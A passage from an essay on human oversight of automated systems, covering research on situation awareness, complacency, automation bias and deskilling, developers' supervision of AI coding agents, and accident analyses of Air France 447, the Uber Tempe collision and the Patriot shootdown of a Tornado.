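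The 1995 experiment compared several ways of dividing this work between participants and an expert system. At one extreme, participants chose a route with no help, and at the other the system did everything. In between, the system could suggest a route and let the participant choose. It could also choose a route itself and proceed either only if the participant agreed (approval by consent) or unless the participant objected (approval by exception). Partway through, the system failed and participants had to decide alone. Endsley and Kiris timed these decisions and asked questions to measure what participants knew about the situation.

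After the failure, participants who had worked with full automation took longer to reach a decision than those who had been choosing by hand, apparently because they understood less about what the facts meant for the driver's goals (Level 2 awareness). They had perceived the facts themselves (Level 1) just as well. Comprehension fell most under full automation and less when participants still had some part in the decision.

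Endsley and Kiris thought passive processing was the most likely cause, mainly because the other two explanations fit the results poorly. If participants had stopped paying attention, they should have missed the facts themselves, but their Level 1 scores were intact. Feedback did not seem to be the cause either, since the automated conditions displayed the same information as the manual one. The conditions differed in whether participants had to use that information to reach a decision.

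The passive processing explanation is an inference by elimination, and the experiment did not measure passive processing directly. A participant can read a figure well enough to repeat it while giving it less attention than someone who needs it, so reduced effort could lower Level 2 scores without affecting Level 1. The slower decisions could also have had more than one cause. People who had been letting the system choose had less recent practice at choosing, and would have needed time to switch to working differently even if they had understood everything.

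The design was also unlikely to reveal much about vigilance, complacency or feedback, because the problems were short and the participants had no aircraft to fly or plant to run at the same time. A control-room operator in the seventh hour of a night shift has far more opportunity to stop watching. The experiment therefore shows that awareness can suffer even when people are watching and the display is unchanged, but it leaves open whether passive processing does more harm than poor monitoring in an ordinary workplace.

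The participants with full automation could have passed a test of whether they had read the screen, so requiring an approver to scroll through the details before a button becomes active would guard against only part of the problem.

Keeping the final decision may still have some value. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared pilots who aimed weapons by hand, pilots whose computer found and identified the target but left the release to them, and pilots whose computer also released the weapon. All of them also had to steer and monitor by hand. Pilots who kept the release decision responded faster on the monitoring task than those with full automation. Making that decision may have kept them more alert, but their reaction times don't show whether they were better at recognising a wrong target. *Level of automation effects on performance,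 situation awareness and workload* and later studies compare such divisions of labour more systematically.

### Monitoring a machine that seldom changes

Participants in the navigation experiment had little else to do. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh instead had participants divide their attention between three tasks in a simple flight simulation. The participants had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, manage the fuel in a set of tanks, and monitor the engine gauges for malfunctions. An automatic system corrected most of the malfunctions, and participants had to catch the ones it missed.

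For some participants, the automation consistently corrected either 14 or 9 of every 16 malfunctions. For others, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. Average reliability was the same in the constant and variable conditions, so the experiment compared consistent with varying reliability. Participants caught 82% of the malfunctions that the variable system missed, but only 33% of those that the constant system missed.

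The researchers also ran the engine task on its own, with no steering or fuel to manage. Participants then detected most of the failures whether the automation was constant or variable. This suggests that the poor result in the first experiment came from how people divided their attention, rather than from an inability to spot malfunctions. Someone with three tasks has to take attention from one of them, and it is easy to take it from a machine that has behaved the same way for an hour.

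An operator's low catch rate can be hard to notice from overall results. Suppose an automatic system corrects 14 of every 16 malfunctions and its operator catches a third of the rest. Over 48 malfunctions, the system corrects 42 and the operator catches 2 of the remaining 6. Together they handle 92%, compared with 88% for the system alone. A manager who saw only the combined figure would have little idea that the operator had missed four of the six malfunctions the system left uncorrected.

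The 1993 experiment is strong evidence that steady automation makes people worse at catching its failures, but weaker evidence that they were complacent. A missed malfunction doesn't show how often someone checked. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki objected that even a person who divided their attention perfectly would miss some failures, because nobody can look at everything at once. To show that an operator was complacent, a researcher would have to work out how often the gauges needed checking and then count how often the operator looked.

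### Awareness, complacency, bias and skill

These terms describe different problems, any of which could have led the developer to approve the deletion. Accident reports and commentaries on AI often use them interchangeably.

| Problem | What has gone wrong | In the database example |
|---|---|---|
| Lost awareness | The person's picture of the situation is incomplete or wrong | The developer thinks the agent is using the test database |
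| Complacency | The person checks less often than the real failure rate warrants | After fifty correct requests, the developer no longer looks at which database a command will change |
| Automation bias | The person accepts the machine's advice in place of their own search for and weighing of evidence | The agent describes the rows as unused, and the developer believes it although a recent order from one of those customers is open in another window |
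| Lost skill | The person can no longer do or judge work they once could | The developer has forgotten too much about database commands to see that this one will delete more rows than intended |

Complacency can lead to false beliefs, since a developer who stops checking will eventually have an outdated understanding of the system. But each can also occur alone. A careful developer might check the configuration, find a database misleadingly named "test", and approve the command in the false belief that it affects only test data.

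In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine while cruising over the Pacific. Kaber and Endsley use the incident as an example of lost awareness, though they give the airline as Air China and the year as 1989. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust, and the pilot did not realise how much it was correcting. Once the autopilot was no longer in control, the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. The recovery shows that the crew knew how to fly a 747, but they did not know the state of this one, and the autopilot had hidden the clearest sign of trouble.

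Complacency is harder to establish from an accident. Two years later a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed on take-off at Detroit because its crew had not set the wing flaps and slats, which provide extra lift at low speed. An automatic warning should have alerted them but did not sound, and only one person aboard survived. Kaber and Endsley say that the crew relied on the warning and failed to check the settings themselves. The crew certainly missed the check, but distraction can also cause that. Showing that the warning system had led them to check less would require evidence from earlier flights, such as how often they had omitted the same step.

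A trial can test for automation bias by giving people wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All had completed twenty hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive language model recommendations that were either all correct or contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Doctors who received only correct advice scored about 85% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 73% for the others.

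Both groups read the same case descriptions, so the doctors given wrong advice had the evidence they needed to reject it. Their training evidently did not protect them fully. But the trial had no group working without a language model, so the 12-point gap is difficult to interpret. Some of it may come from errors the doctors would not have made alone, and some may come from cases they would have got wrong anyway but that correct advice helped the other group get right. It is also unclear from the scores whether doctors stopped looking for evidence or weighed it and were persuaded by the advice.

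To detect lost skill, a researcher has to take the machine away. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) did roughly this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, using records from four centres in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. They compared only examinations done without the software, before and after its introduction. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4%.

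A drop of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, but the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed at the same time. The doctors may also have kept their skill but searched less carefully once they were used to having help. That change of habit might reverse sooner than a lost ability to recognise growths. The study doesn't test Bainbridge's warning about later generations, because these were experienced doctors who had learned to find adenomas without the software.

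### Developers who delegate their code

AI agents raise the same questions for software developers, who used to know their code because they had written it. Most of the evidence so far comes from developers' accounts of their own work.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Sixteen of them used agents at least several times a week, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, but did not observe the work, test anyone's understanding or count missed errors.

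Several developers described becoming distant from code they still had to review. One called their understanding of an agent's code "very surface level" and recalled that a small change, such as the size of a font, took a while because they first had to work out how code they hadn't written was organised. Another compared reviewing an agent's work to reading somebody else's handwriting. After every correction, the developer felt obliged to review everything again, because an agent told to fix one fault might also change something elsewhere.

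Hardly any of the developers watched the agent while it worked. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning, and those who looked at the logs usually skimmed them. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest a reason other than complacency. The developers had divided their work into small tasks that an agent could finish quickly, and they planned to inspect the result. If a mistake is easy to find and undo afterwards, there may be little need to watch for it. This reasoning doesn't extend to a two-hour task with access to a live database, where mistakes can be harder to find and undo.

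Developers often put more effort into the plan. They discussed the design with the agent, questioned its choices and sometimes wrote the most important piece of code themselves. Participants in Endsley and Kiris's automated conditions lacked this kind of active involvement, so it may well improve a developer's understanding of what should happen. But some developers then treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. One said they looked at the plan and the result and didn't care what the agent did in between.

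A plan is a projection made before the work begins. Suppose a developer has read every line of a plan that correctly has the agent deleting old rows from the test database. If an old configuration file later causes the agent to connect to the live database, the plan no longer matches the situation. A developer who rereads it at the approval point will feel well informed and see no reason to look further. The developers knew that agents could depart from instructions, and one estimated that an agent's explanations of its actions were wrong about 10% of the time, but checking a plan takes far less effort than checking the code.

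Some developers also reviewed test results instead of the code, which is reasonable if the tests cover everything that matters. One said people would have to take full responsibility for the tests, but if they could guarantee them, nobody would need to read the code. In the database example, though, a test could confirm that the command deletes rows older than a certain date without showing whose rows they are.

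Dhanorkar and colleagues also saw signs of automation bias when developers worked outside their expertise. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month before. They had reviewed every line and thought the code looked legitimate, but admitted they were no judge of Go. This doesn't quite fit the definition of automation bias, because the developer did search for evidence but lacked the knowledge to interpret it. It isn't lost skill either, since the developer never had it. Agents make this situation more common because they let people produce work they couldn't have attempted before.

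The interviews suggest that delegation doesn't make everyone careless. A developer whose code formed part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues needed someone who knew exactly how it worked. Others let agents run freely when building a prototype that they might soon throw away. The researchers initially disagreed about the shortcuts, which one saw as risky and another as a way of coping. They settled on calling the shortcuts imperfect but necessary, which fairly summarizes the developers' motives but doesn't establish how many errors get through.

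*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar findings from a second group of developers, based on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of another 115. They understood agents mainly through what they could observe and review, such as changed files and logs, and were less sure about the agent's decisions and its use of data behind the scenes. This evidence is again self-reported, so it covers only the gaps in knowledge that the developers recognised. Unrecognised gaps are more dangerous because an approver doesn't know to investigate them.

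A few studies have measured comprehension or reviewing behavior more directly. Salerno and colleagues report that Balepur and colleagues found weaker code comprehension among students using coding agents, even though the students were better at completing the initial task. They also describe an eye-tracking study in which reviewers looked longer at code labelled as written by a language model but did not review it more thoroughly overall. The reviewers' behavior differed from their intentions, which is a reason to be cautious about evidence from interviews.

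In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI systems degrades the abilities that oversight requires. Their evidence combines measured effects, self-reports and findings from older forms of automation. There is fairly good evidence that people understand work less well when they delegate it. It is plausible that supervising agents gradually makes a competent person worse at supervision, but showing this requires studies that follow the same people for months and then test them without the agent. The colonoscopy records come closest, but they concern a different skill and a much simpler machine.

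*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) suggests that the way people use AI assistance affects how much they learn. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 developers to complete short programming tasks with or without an AI assistant, using a software library that was new to them. On a quiz taken afterwards without the assistant, those who had used it averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The assistant answered questions in a side panel and did not act on its own, so the developers delegated less than they would have by handing the task to an agent.

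Among the developers who had the assistant, those who let it do nearly all the work tended to score below 40%, while those who asked it for explanations or asked conceptual questions scored 65% or more. The developers chose their own way of working, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with. But the pattern fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, since the people who did best were still working things out for themselves.

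## Whether more automation always makes recovery worse

If people lose awareness because a machine does the routine work, a better machine might leave them less prepared for when it fails. Endsley called this the automation conundrum in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). In her slides for a later talk, *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (2018), she wrote that as designers add automation and make it more reliable and robust (able to handle a wider range of conditions), operators become less likely to know critical information and be able to take over when needed.

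### The automation conundrum

Endsley's conundrum has three premises: more reliable automation makes operators less engaged in the task, less engaged operators are less aware of the situation, and less aware operators fail more often when they have to take over. Endsley argues that trust also contributes, because operators who trust the machine spend more time looking elsewhere. The conundrum covers only what happens once someone has to take over, not how often that happens, and better automation should make takeovers rarer.

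Giving more of a task to a machine seems to make people less engaged, as the weapon-aiming experiment suggests. It is less clear that making the machine more reliable has the same effect. The engine-gauge experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh mainly compared steady with fluctuating automation, though it is often taken as evidence about reliability. Very reliable automation is usually also steady, so the effects of reliability and steadiness are hard to separate in ordinary work.

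Engagement also depends on the person's reasons for paying attention. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, note that automated driving has sometimes improved drivers' awareness when they were motivated to stay attentive. They suggest that a driver who no longer has to steer has more visual and mental capacity to spare. Another driver might use that capacity to read messages. Automation therefore reduces engagement only if people use the freed attention for something else.

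### Choosing an action and carrying it out

Endsley and David Kaber tested the link between involvement and awareness in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. They divided a simulated control task into monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. The level of automation determined whether the person, the computer or both did each part. Thirty participants worked at various levels, and the researchers made the automation fail several times to test how well people recovered.

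While the automation was working, performance improved most when the computer carried out the chosen option. When the automation failed, people who no longer did this part of the task themselves recovered less well. This fits the conundrum, and it applies to approvers too, because under approval by consent the machine carries out the action. The finding suggests that an approver may struggle to recover if an approved action goes wrong halfway, but it has less bearing on whether they can judge the proposal beforehand.

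When the computer selected an option, performance improved only slightly, but participants had a lower workload and higher situation awareness. This higher awareness is the opposite of what the conundrum predicts and of what Endsley and Kiris found in 1995. One possible reason is that the earlier experiment used short written problems, which gave participants little to watch, while the later one used a situation that kept changing. Leaving the choice to the computer may have given participants more time to watch that situation.

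When a person and a computer generated options together, performance was significantly worse than when either did it alone. Giving people more of the work can therefore make performance worse, so a designer who wants to keep them involved has to consider which part they will do.

### What the pooled experiments found

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call the trade-off between routine performance and recovery the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Linda Onnasch, of 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of one part of the work, or if it also does later parts, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

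The experiments used very different tasks and seldom reported how large their effects were, so the researchers compared rankings. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, treating differences that weren't statistically significant as ties. They calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and 0 if there is no relationship. With three conditions and no ties, for example, there are three pairs. If two pairs are in the same order in both rankings and one is reversed, tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33.

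| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after people had to resume the task | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

On average, more automation went with better routine performance, lower workload, poorer awareness and poorer recovery. The tau values measure how consistently the results pointed in one direction, so a tau of −0.34 doesn't mean people recovered 34% less well. A small loss in every experiment would produce a stronger average tau than a severe loss in half of them.

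Five experiments found less awareness with more automation, four found no difference and two found more awareness. The average decline was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, in a test that looked only for a decline). The researchers also counted some errors, such as following wrong advice from the machine, as signs of poor awareness. That makes it harder to use the same data to show that poor awareness causes errors, for the reason Flach and Dekker gave about accident reports.

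The trade-off looked much stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose an action. The average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. Onnasch and her colleagues therefore recommended keeping operators at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions where recovery is a serious concern. The advice is sensible, but only two of the six experiments contributed to the recovery figure, and Endsley and Kaber's participants were more aware when the computer chose. Both are reasons not to treat the boundary between analysing information and choosing an action as a general rule.

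### Nuclear operators

Most of the people in these experiments were students, so Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the trade-off among professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator used computerised procedures to test the pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. In every scenario, a relief valve failed to close. The crews' awareness scores rose with the degree of automation, which had no effect on their workload or on how they dealt with the fault. If the trade-off had applied, crews with more automation should have known less and handled the fault worse.

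Jamieson and Skraaning had already presented other simulator studies in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). In one of them, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting awareness, workload or the handling of failures. However, most participants were engineers working alone, and they didn't have to use the automated procedures. The slides also compare six experiments in more realistic settings, including this one and the valve experiment. Five of the six measured awareness, and none found that it fell with more automation.

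The slides raise a more basic doubt about what "more automation" means in a real plant, where dozens of devices regulate temperatures, block unsafe actions and switch groups of components on and off. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to rank six scenarios from an earlier experiment by how automated they were. They counted how often the automatic devices acted, how long they were active and how much the operators did by hand. Almost any ranking was possible, depending on the formula. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they question why design guidance should depend on a scale with so little proven predictive value.

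Wickens and colleagues replied that the valve experiment was not a proper test. Their most convincing objection was to its measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important certain plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. An operator could know that the valve's position was important without knowing that the valve was open. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence that crews knew more about what was happening.

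They also objected that the valve had failed while the procedure system was still working. A working aid might well help a crew manage a fault elsewhere. But the open valve prevented the automated procedure from continuing, so the crew had to step in. The autopilot on the China Airlines 747 was also working when the engine lost power. Faults in other equipment are a normal reason for people to take over from automation, so a theory of recovery that left them out would be of limited use.

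The experiment had only eight crews in each condition, so it might have missed a real difference in how they handled the fault. Jamieson and Skraaning later added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect. Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that nobody had measured routine performance, which is necessary to test for a trade-off, and that the operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with higher automation. They conceded that their own meta-analysis had lacked real operators in complex settings, and concluded that the question was still open. There is reasonable support for the trade-off in novices doing fairly simple tasks, but it is too early to assume that it either applies to trained crews or doesn't.

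### Fewer failures, handled worse

Even if the conundrum is entirely correct, better automation can still be safer. The share of runs that end badly is the share in which the automation fails, multiplied by the share of those failures that operators do not recover. Suppose a system fails once in 100 runs and its operators recover 80% of the failures. In 1,000 runs there are 10 failures, and 2 end badly. An improved system fails once in 1,000 runs, but its operators have had so little practice that they recover only 30% of the failures. On average, 0.7 runs in 1,000 now end badly, about a third as many as before.

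The gain in reliability has to be large enough to make up for the loss in recovery. With recovery at 30%, if the new system had instead failed once in 200 runs, 3.5 of the 5 failures in 1,000 runs would have ended badly, which is worse than before. The break-even point is about one failure in 350 runs. Greater use can also cancel the gain. A company that trusts the improved system enough to run it three times as often will have slightly more bad outcomes in total than before, although each run is safer.

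The comparison also changes if the remaining failures are the most severe. Designers usually remove the common and well-understood faults first. If 9 of the original 10 failures were ordinary and 1 was severe, an improved system that eliminates the ordinary ones leaves only the severe one.

| In 1,000 runs | Original system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failures | 9, of which 1.5 end badly | None |
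| Severe failures | 1, of which 0.5 end badly | 1, of which 0.7 end badly |
| All bad outcomes | 2 | 0.7 |

The totals are the same as before, but severe accidents have risen from 0.5 to 0.7 per 1,000 runs. If a severe accident does the same damage as an ordinary one, the improved system is clearly better. The two systems do equal damage when a severe accident is 7.5 times as harmful as an ordinary one, and beyond that the original system does less damage. The original system would therefore be the better choice for a process in which ordinary failures spoil a batch and severe ones kill people.

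The table also shows that a fall in the recovery rate can be misleading. The overall rate fell from 80% to 30%, but operators of the original system recovered only 50% of the severe failures. Most of the decline occurred because the easy failures had gone, and only the drop from 50% to 30% reflects people getting worse at the same job. An organisation that tracks only the overall rate can't distinguish the two causes.

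Endsley's slides list the miles that self-driving cars tested in California drove per disengagement, which is when the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. Google's cars, later Waymo's, averaged 1,244 miles per disengagement in 2015 and 5,596 in 2017, about 4.5 times as far. If their drivers had mishandled 5% of takeovers in 2015, they would have had to mishandle more than 22% in 2017 for the number of mishandled takeovers per mile to rise. The 5% is invented, and many disengagements would have been harmless anyway, but the calculation shows how quickly greater reliability can compensate for poorer recovery.

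### Returning tasks to the operator

Endsley lists adaptive automation as one way to improve oversight. An adaptive system changes the division of work over time, for example by returning a task to the person for a while before the machine resumes it. De Winter and colleagues describe several possible triggers for these changes, including a new phase of the task and physiological signs that a driver is distracted. Relying on signs of distraction alone seems risky, since it gives drivers control when they are least prepared for it.

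Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested the idea in 1996, in a flight simulation like the one with the engine gauges. Automation handled the gauges for about 40 minutes, and everyone was poor at catching its failures. Some participants then did the task by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed, and afterwards they caught significantly more failures than participants whose gauges had stayed automated. This worked both when everyone in the group got the task back and when only those who had monitored poorly did. This is good evidence that a short period of manual work can improve monitoring, but it doesn't show how long the benefit would last over a working week or whether people would also be better at taking over in an emergency.

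Switching work back and forth is also risky because each return is a small takeover, and the operator has to know who is responsible for what. De Winter and colleagues cite evidence that people more often mistake an automated system's state when it has many modes or changes mode by itself. An adaptive system may have both features, so it could make an operator more aware of the plant but less sure of what the automation is doing.

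Designers can avoid the switching by having the person and machine work at the same time. In a car with haptic shared control, the steering wheel applies a gentle force towards the automation's target path, and the driver can follow or resist it. Supporters want it to keep drivers involved so that they catch the automation's errors, and don't expect it to improve ordinary driving much. De Winter and his co-authors disagreed about its merits but eventually settled on shared control for moderately complex surroundings and full handover for simple ones, although few experiments have compared the two directly.

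Which task is returned to the operator also matters, because some skills last longer than others. De Winter and colleagues cite research showing that people retain continuous tracking skills, such as holding an aircraft steady, better than procedures made up of separate steps. An operator who gets back only hands-on control may therefore be practising a skill they would have kept anyway. But tracking skills also decline after a long gap. In a 1958 experiment, participants returned to a model aeroplane one or two years after learning to keep it level. For the first fifteen minutes, longer than many emergencies last, they performed worse than at the end of training.

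## Three accidents examined level by level

The pilots of Air France flight 447 had less than four and a half minutes between taking over from the autopilot and hitting the sea. The crew of a Patriot missile battery in Kuwait had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and a test driver in Tempe, Arizona, had a few seconds to brake. In each case, official investigators reconstructed what the equipment was doing and much of what the people could see. We can therefore ask whether any fact that would have helped was missing, available but unnoticed, or noticed by someone who drew the wrong conclusion. In Endsley's list of errors, missing and unnoticed facts belong to Level 1, and wrong conclusions belong to Levels 2 and 3.

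### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit, with the one on the right flying and the other monitoring. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected at 35,000 feet.

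The aircraft stalled about a minute later. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The times below come from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Instruments and warnings | Crew |
|---|---|---|
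| 0 seconds | The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. The speed on the left screen drops from about 275 knots to 60 | The pilot flying takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The standby speed display is soon wrong too | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The left screen is correct again, at 223 knots | The monitoring pilot has noticed the climb and asked the other several times to descend |
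| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and lasts 54 seconds | The pilot flying raises the nose again, with the thrust levers at take-off power |
| About 1 minute | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots | The pilot flying keeps raising the nose, and the climb ends at about 38,000 feet |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | Within seconds the speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops | The captain returns |
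| About 2 minutes 12 seconds | The speeds and the stall warning come back | The pilot flying has lowered the nose |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings end | |

At first the pilots had no reliable airspeed reading, but this lasted only 29 seconds on the left screen and about half a minute longer on the standby display. They noticed the problem almost at once. The monitoring pilot also announced that the flight controls had switched to "alternate law", a mode in which the aircraft no longer stops a pilot from raising the nose into a stall. The pilots therefore had good Level 1 awareness of these facts.

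The crew's situation awareness first failed at Level 2. The BEA concluded that they never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous training season, but the exercise was set shortly after take-off. Some Air France pilots told investigators that it also produced no fault messages, because every sensor supplied the same wrong speed. The failure on the accident flight happened in cruise and produced a series of messages, which the monitoring pilot read out in a disorganised way. The pilots may have had a mental model of the problem but failed to recognise it in this form.

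The stall warning is harder to classify. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, an account in the aviation press, the pilots never mentioned the warning, the shaking that comes before a stall, or the stall itself. They may have been too overloaded to take in the sound (a Level 1 error), or they may have heard it and dismissed it as another false reading (a Level 2 error). The voice recording therefore can't show which error occurred. The BEA's finding that the crew failed to diagnose the stall fits either error.

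The warning also became misleading. It stopped when the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its wings far past the stalling angle, and started again when the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose. A pilot who judged each action by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was wrong. The captain needed to know what had happened in the previous minute and a half, but the warning, which was the clearest sign of it, stopped within seconds of his return.

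Almost three and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the pilot flying said that they were about to reach 10,000 feet. He could read the altitude and predict where it was heading, although nobody had worked out why they were falling. A person can make a correct Level 3 prediction by extending a trend, without the Level 2 understanding needed to change the trend.

Saying that the crew lost situation awareness would add nothing to this account and would blur parts of it. The phrase covers both the seconds when the airspeed reading was missing and the later period when it was back and the stall warning was sounding. It also obscures the pilot's first handling of the controls, which may have been a failure of skill more than of knowledge. The BEA listed these events separately, and its 41 recommendations covered pilot training, cockpit design and the captain's relief, among other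 things. Investigators also looked at decisions made long before the flight. AVweb reports that Europe's aviation safety agency had confirmed how serious probe icing was but had decided not to make replacement probes mandatory. Airbus and Air France knew of the problem, and work to fit new probes had begun two days before the crash.

### The Tempe collision

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber employed an operator to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and take over in an emergency. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. Unlike the Air France pilots, who had to interpret a confusing emergency, she had to notice one after a long period with very little to do.

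The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the car's data with video of the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
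| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that the object will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes the classification to "bicycle", still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes it back to "other", now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes it to "bicycle", directly in the car's path, and starts a one-second delay before any emergency response | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
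| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control when the operator intervenes | Turns the steering wheel |

The software made poor predictions because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. It had tracked the pedestrian for more than four seconds, but each time it reclassified her, it lost the record of her movement across the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

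Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe.

The operator could not see what the system had detected, how it had classified it or whether it was withholding braking. A tablet on the dashboard displayed the route and the car's movement, but none of this information. However, the road had street lighting, and investigators found that the operator would have had a clear line of sight to the pedestrian from the moment the system first detected her. The decisive error was therefore a failure to look, which is a Level 1 error, and there is no sign that the operator misinterpreted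 anything she saw.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to avoid the crash. The car was coming out of a curve, so even a careful driver might not have seen her immediately. The driver would have had to brake as hard as possible within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight section.

That was probably enough time for someone who braked on sight. But Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the system had misclassified something. An attentive operator might have spent part of the 1.9 seconds waiting to see whether the car would respond. The car was also starting to slow slightly for a planned right turn, which could have looked like a reaction to the pedestrian. The operator needed to watch the road, but would still have had to guess what the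 car was going to do.

Investigators rarely have such good evidence about attention. While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes, and on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but it had recorded no activity. Records from a streaming service showed that a television programme had been playing on her phone throughout the trip.

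The NTSB gave this distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency. The video partly meets Moray and Inagaki's demand that researchers count how often a person looks. But it doesn't show how she behaved when driving an ordinary car, so researchers can't use it to separate the effect of her trust in the automation from the appeal of the programme. Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking its phone policy in the eleven months to February 2018, which suggests that the job itself encouraged distraction. But managers usually checked the videos only after somebody had reported a possible violation, so these cases don't show how common violations were.

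The investigators also blamed the company's risk assessment, its supervision of operators and its failure to guard against complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one. It had also had Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking switch off while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its standard braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the rest.

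"She was looking at her phone" is a better description than "loss of situation awareness", because the camera recorded where she was looking but nothing recorded her state of mind. Stanton's idea of distributed awareness is more useful here, because the car's computer had information about an object in the road for more than five seconds, while the person responsible for emergency braking received an alert only a fifth of a second before the crash.

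### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar, classifies them by computer and launches missiles at those it identifies as threats. This one was protecting ground troops from ballistic missiles, but its rules also let it defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters.

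The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A symbol on the Patriot crew's radar display indicated that such a missile was coming directly towards them. The crew checked the track with Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a system that sends a radio signal to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, and got no response. They had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They fired, and their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet.

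This is the closest of the three cases to approval, because the computer supplied a classification and people decided whether to act on it. Delay could also be dangerous, because if the classification had been right, a crew that hesitated too long might have been killed.

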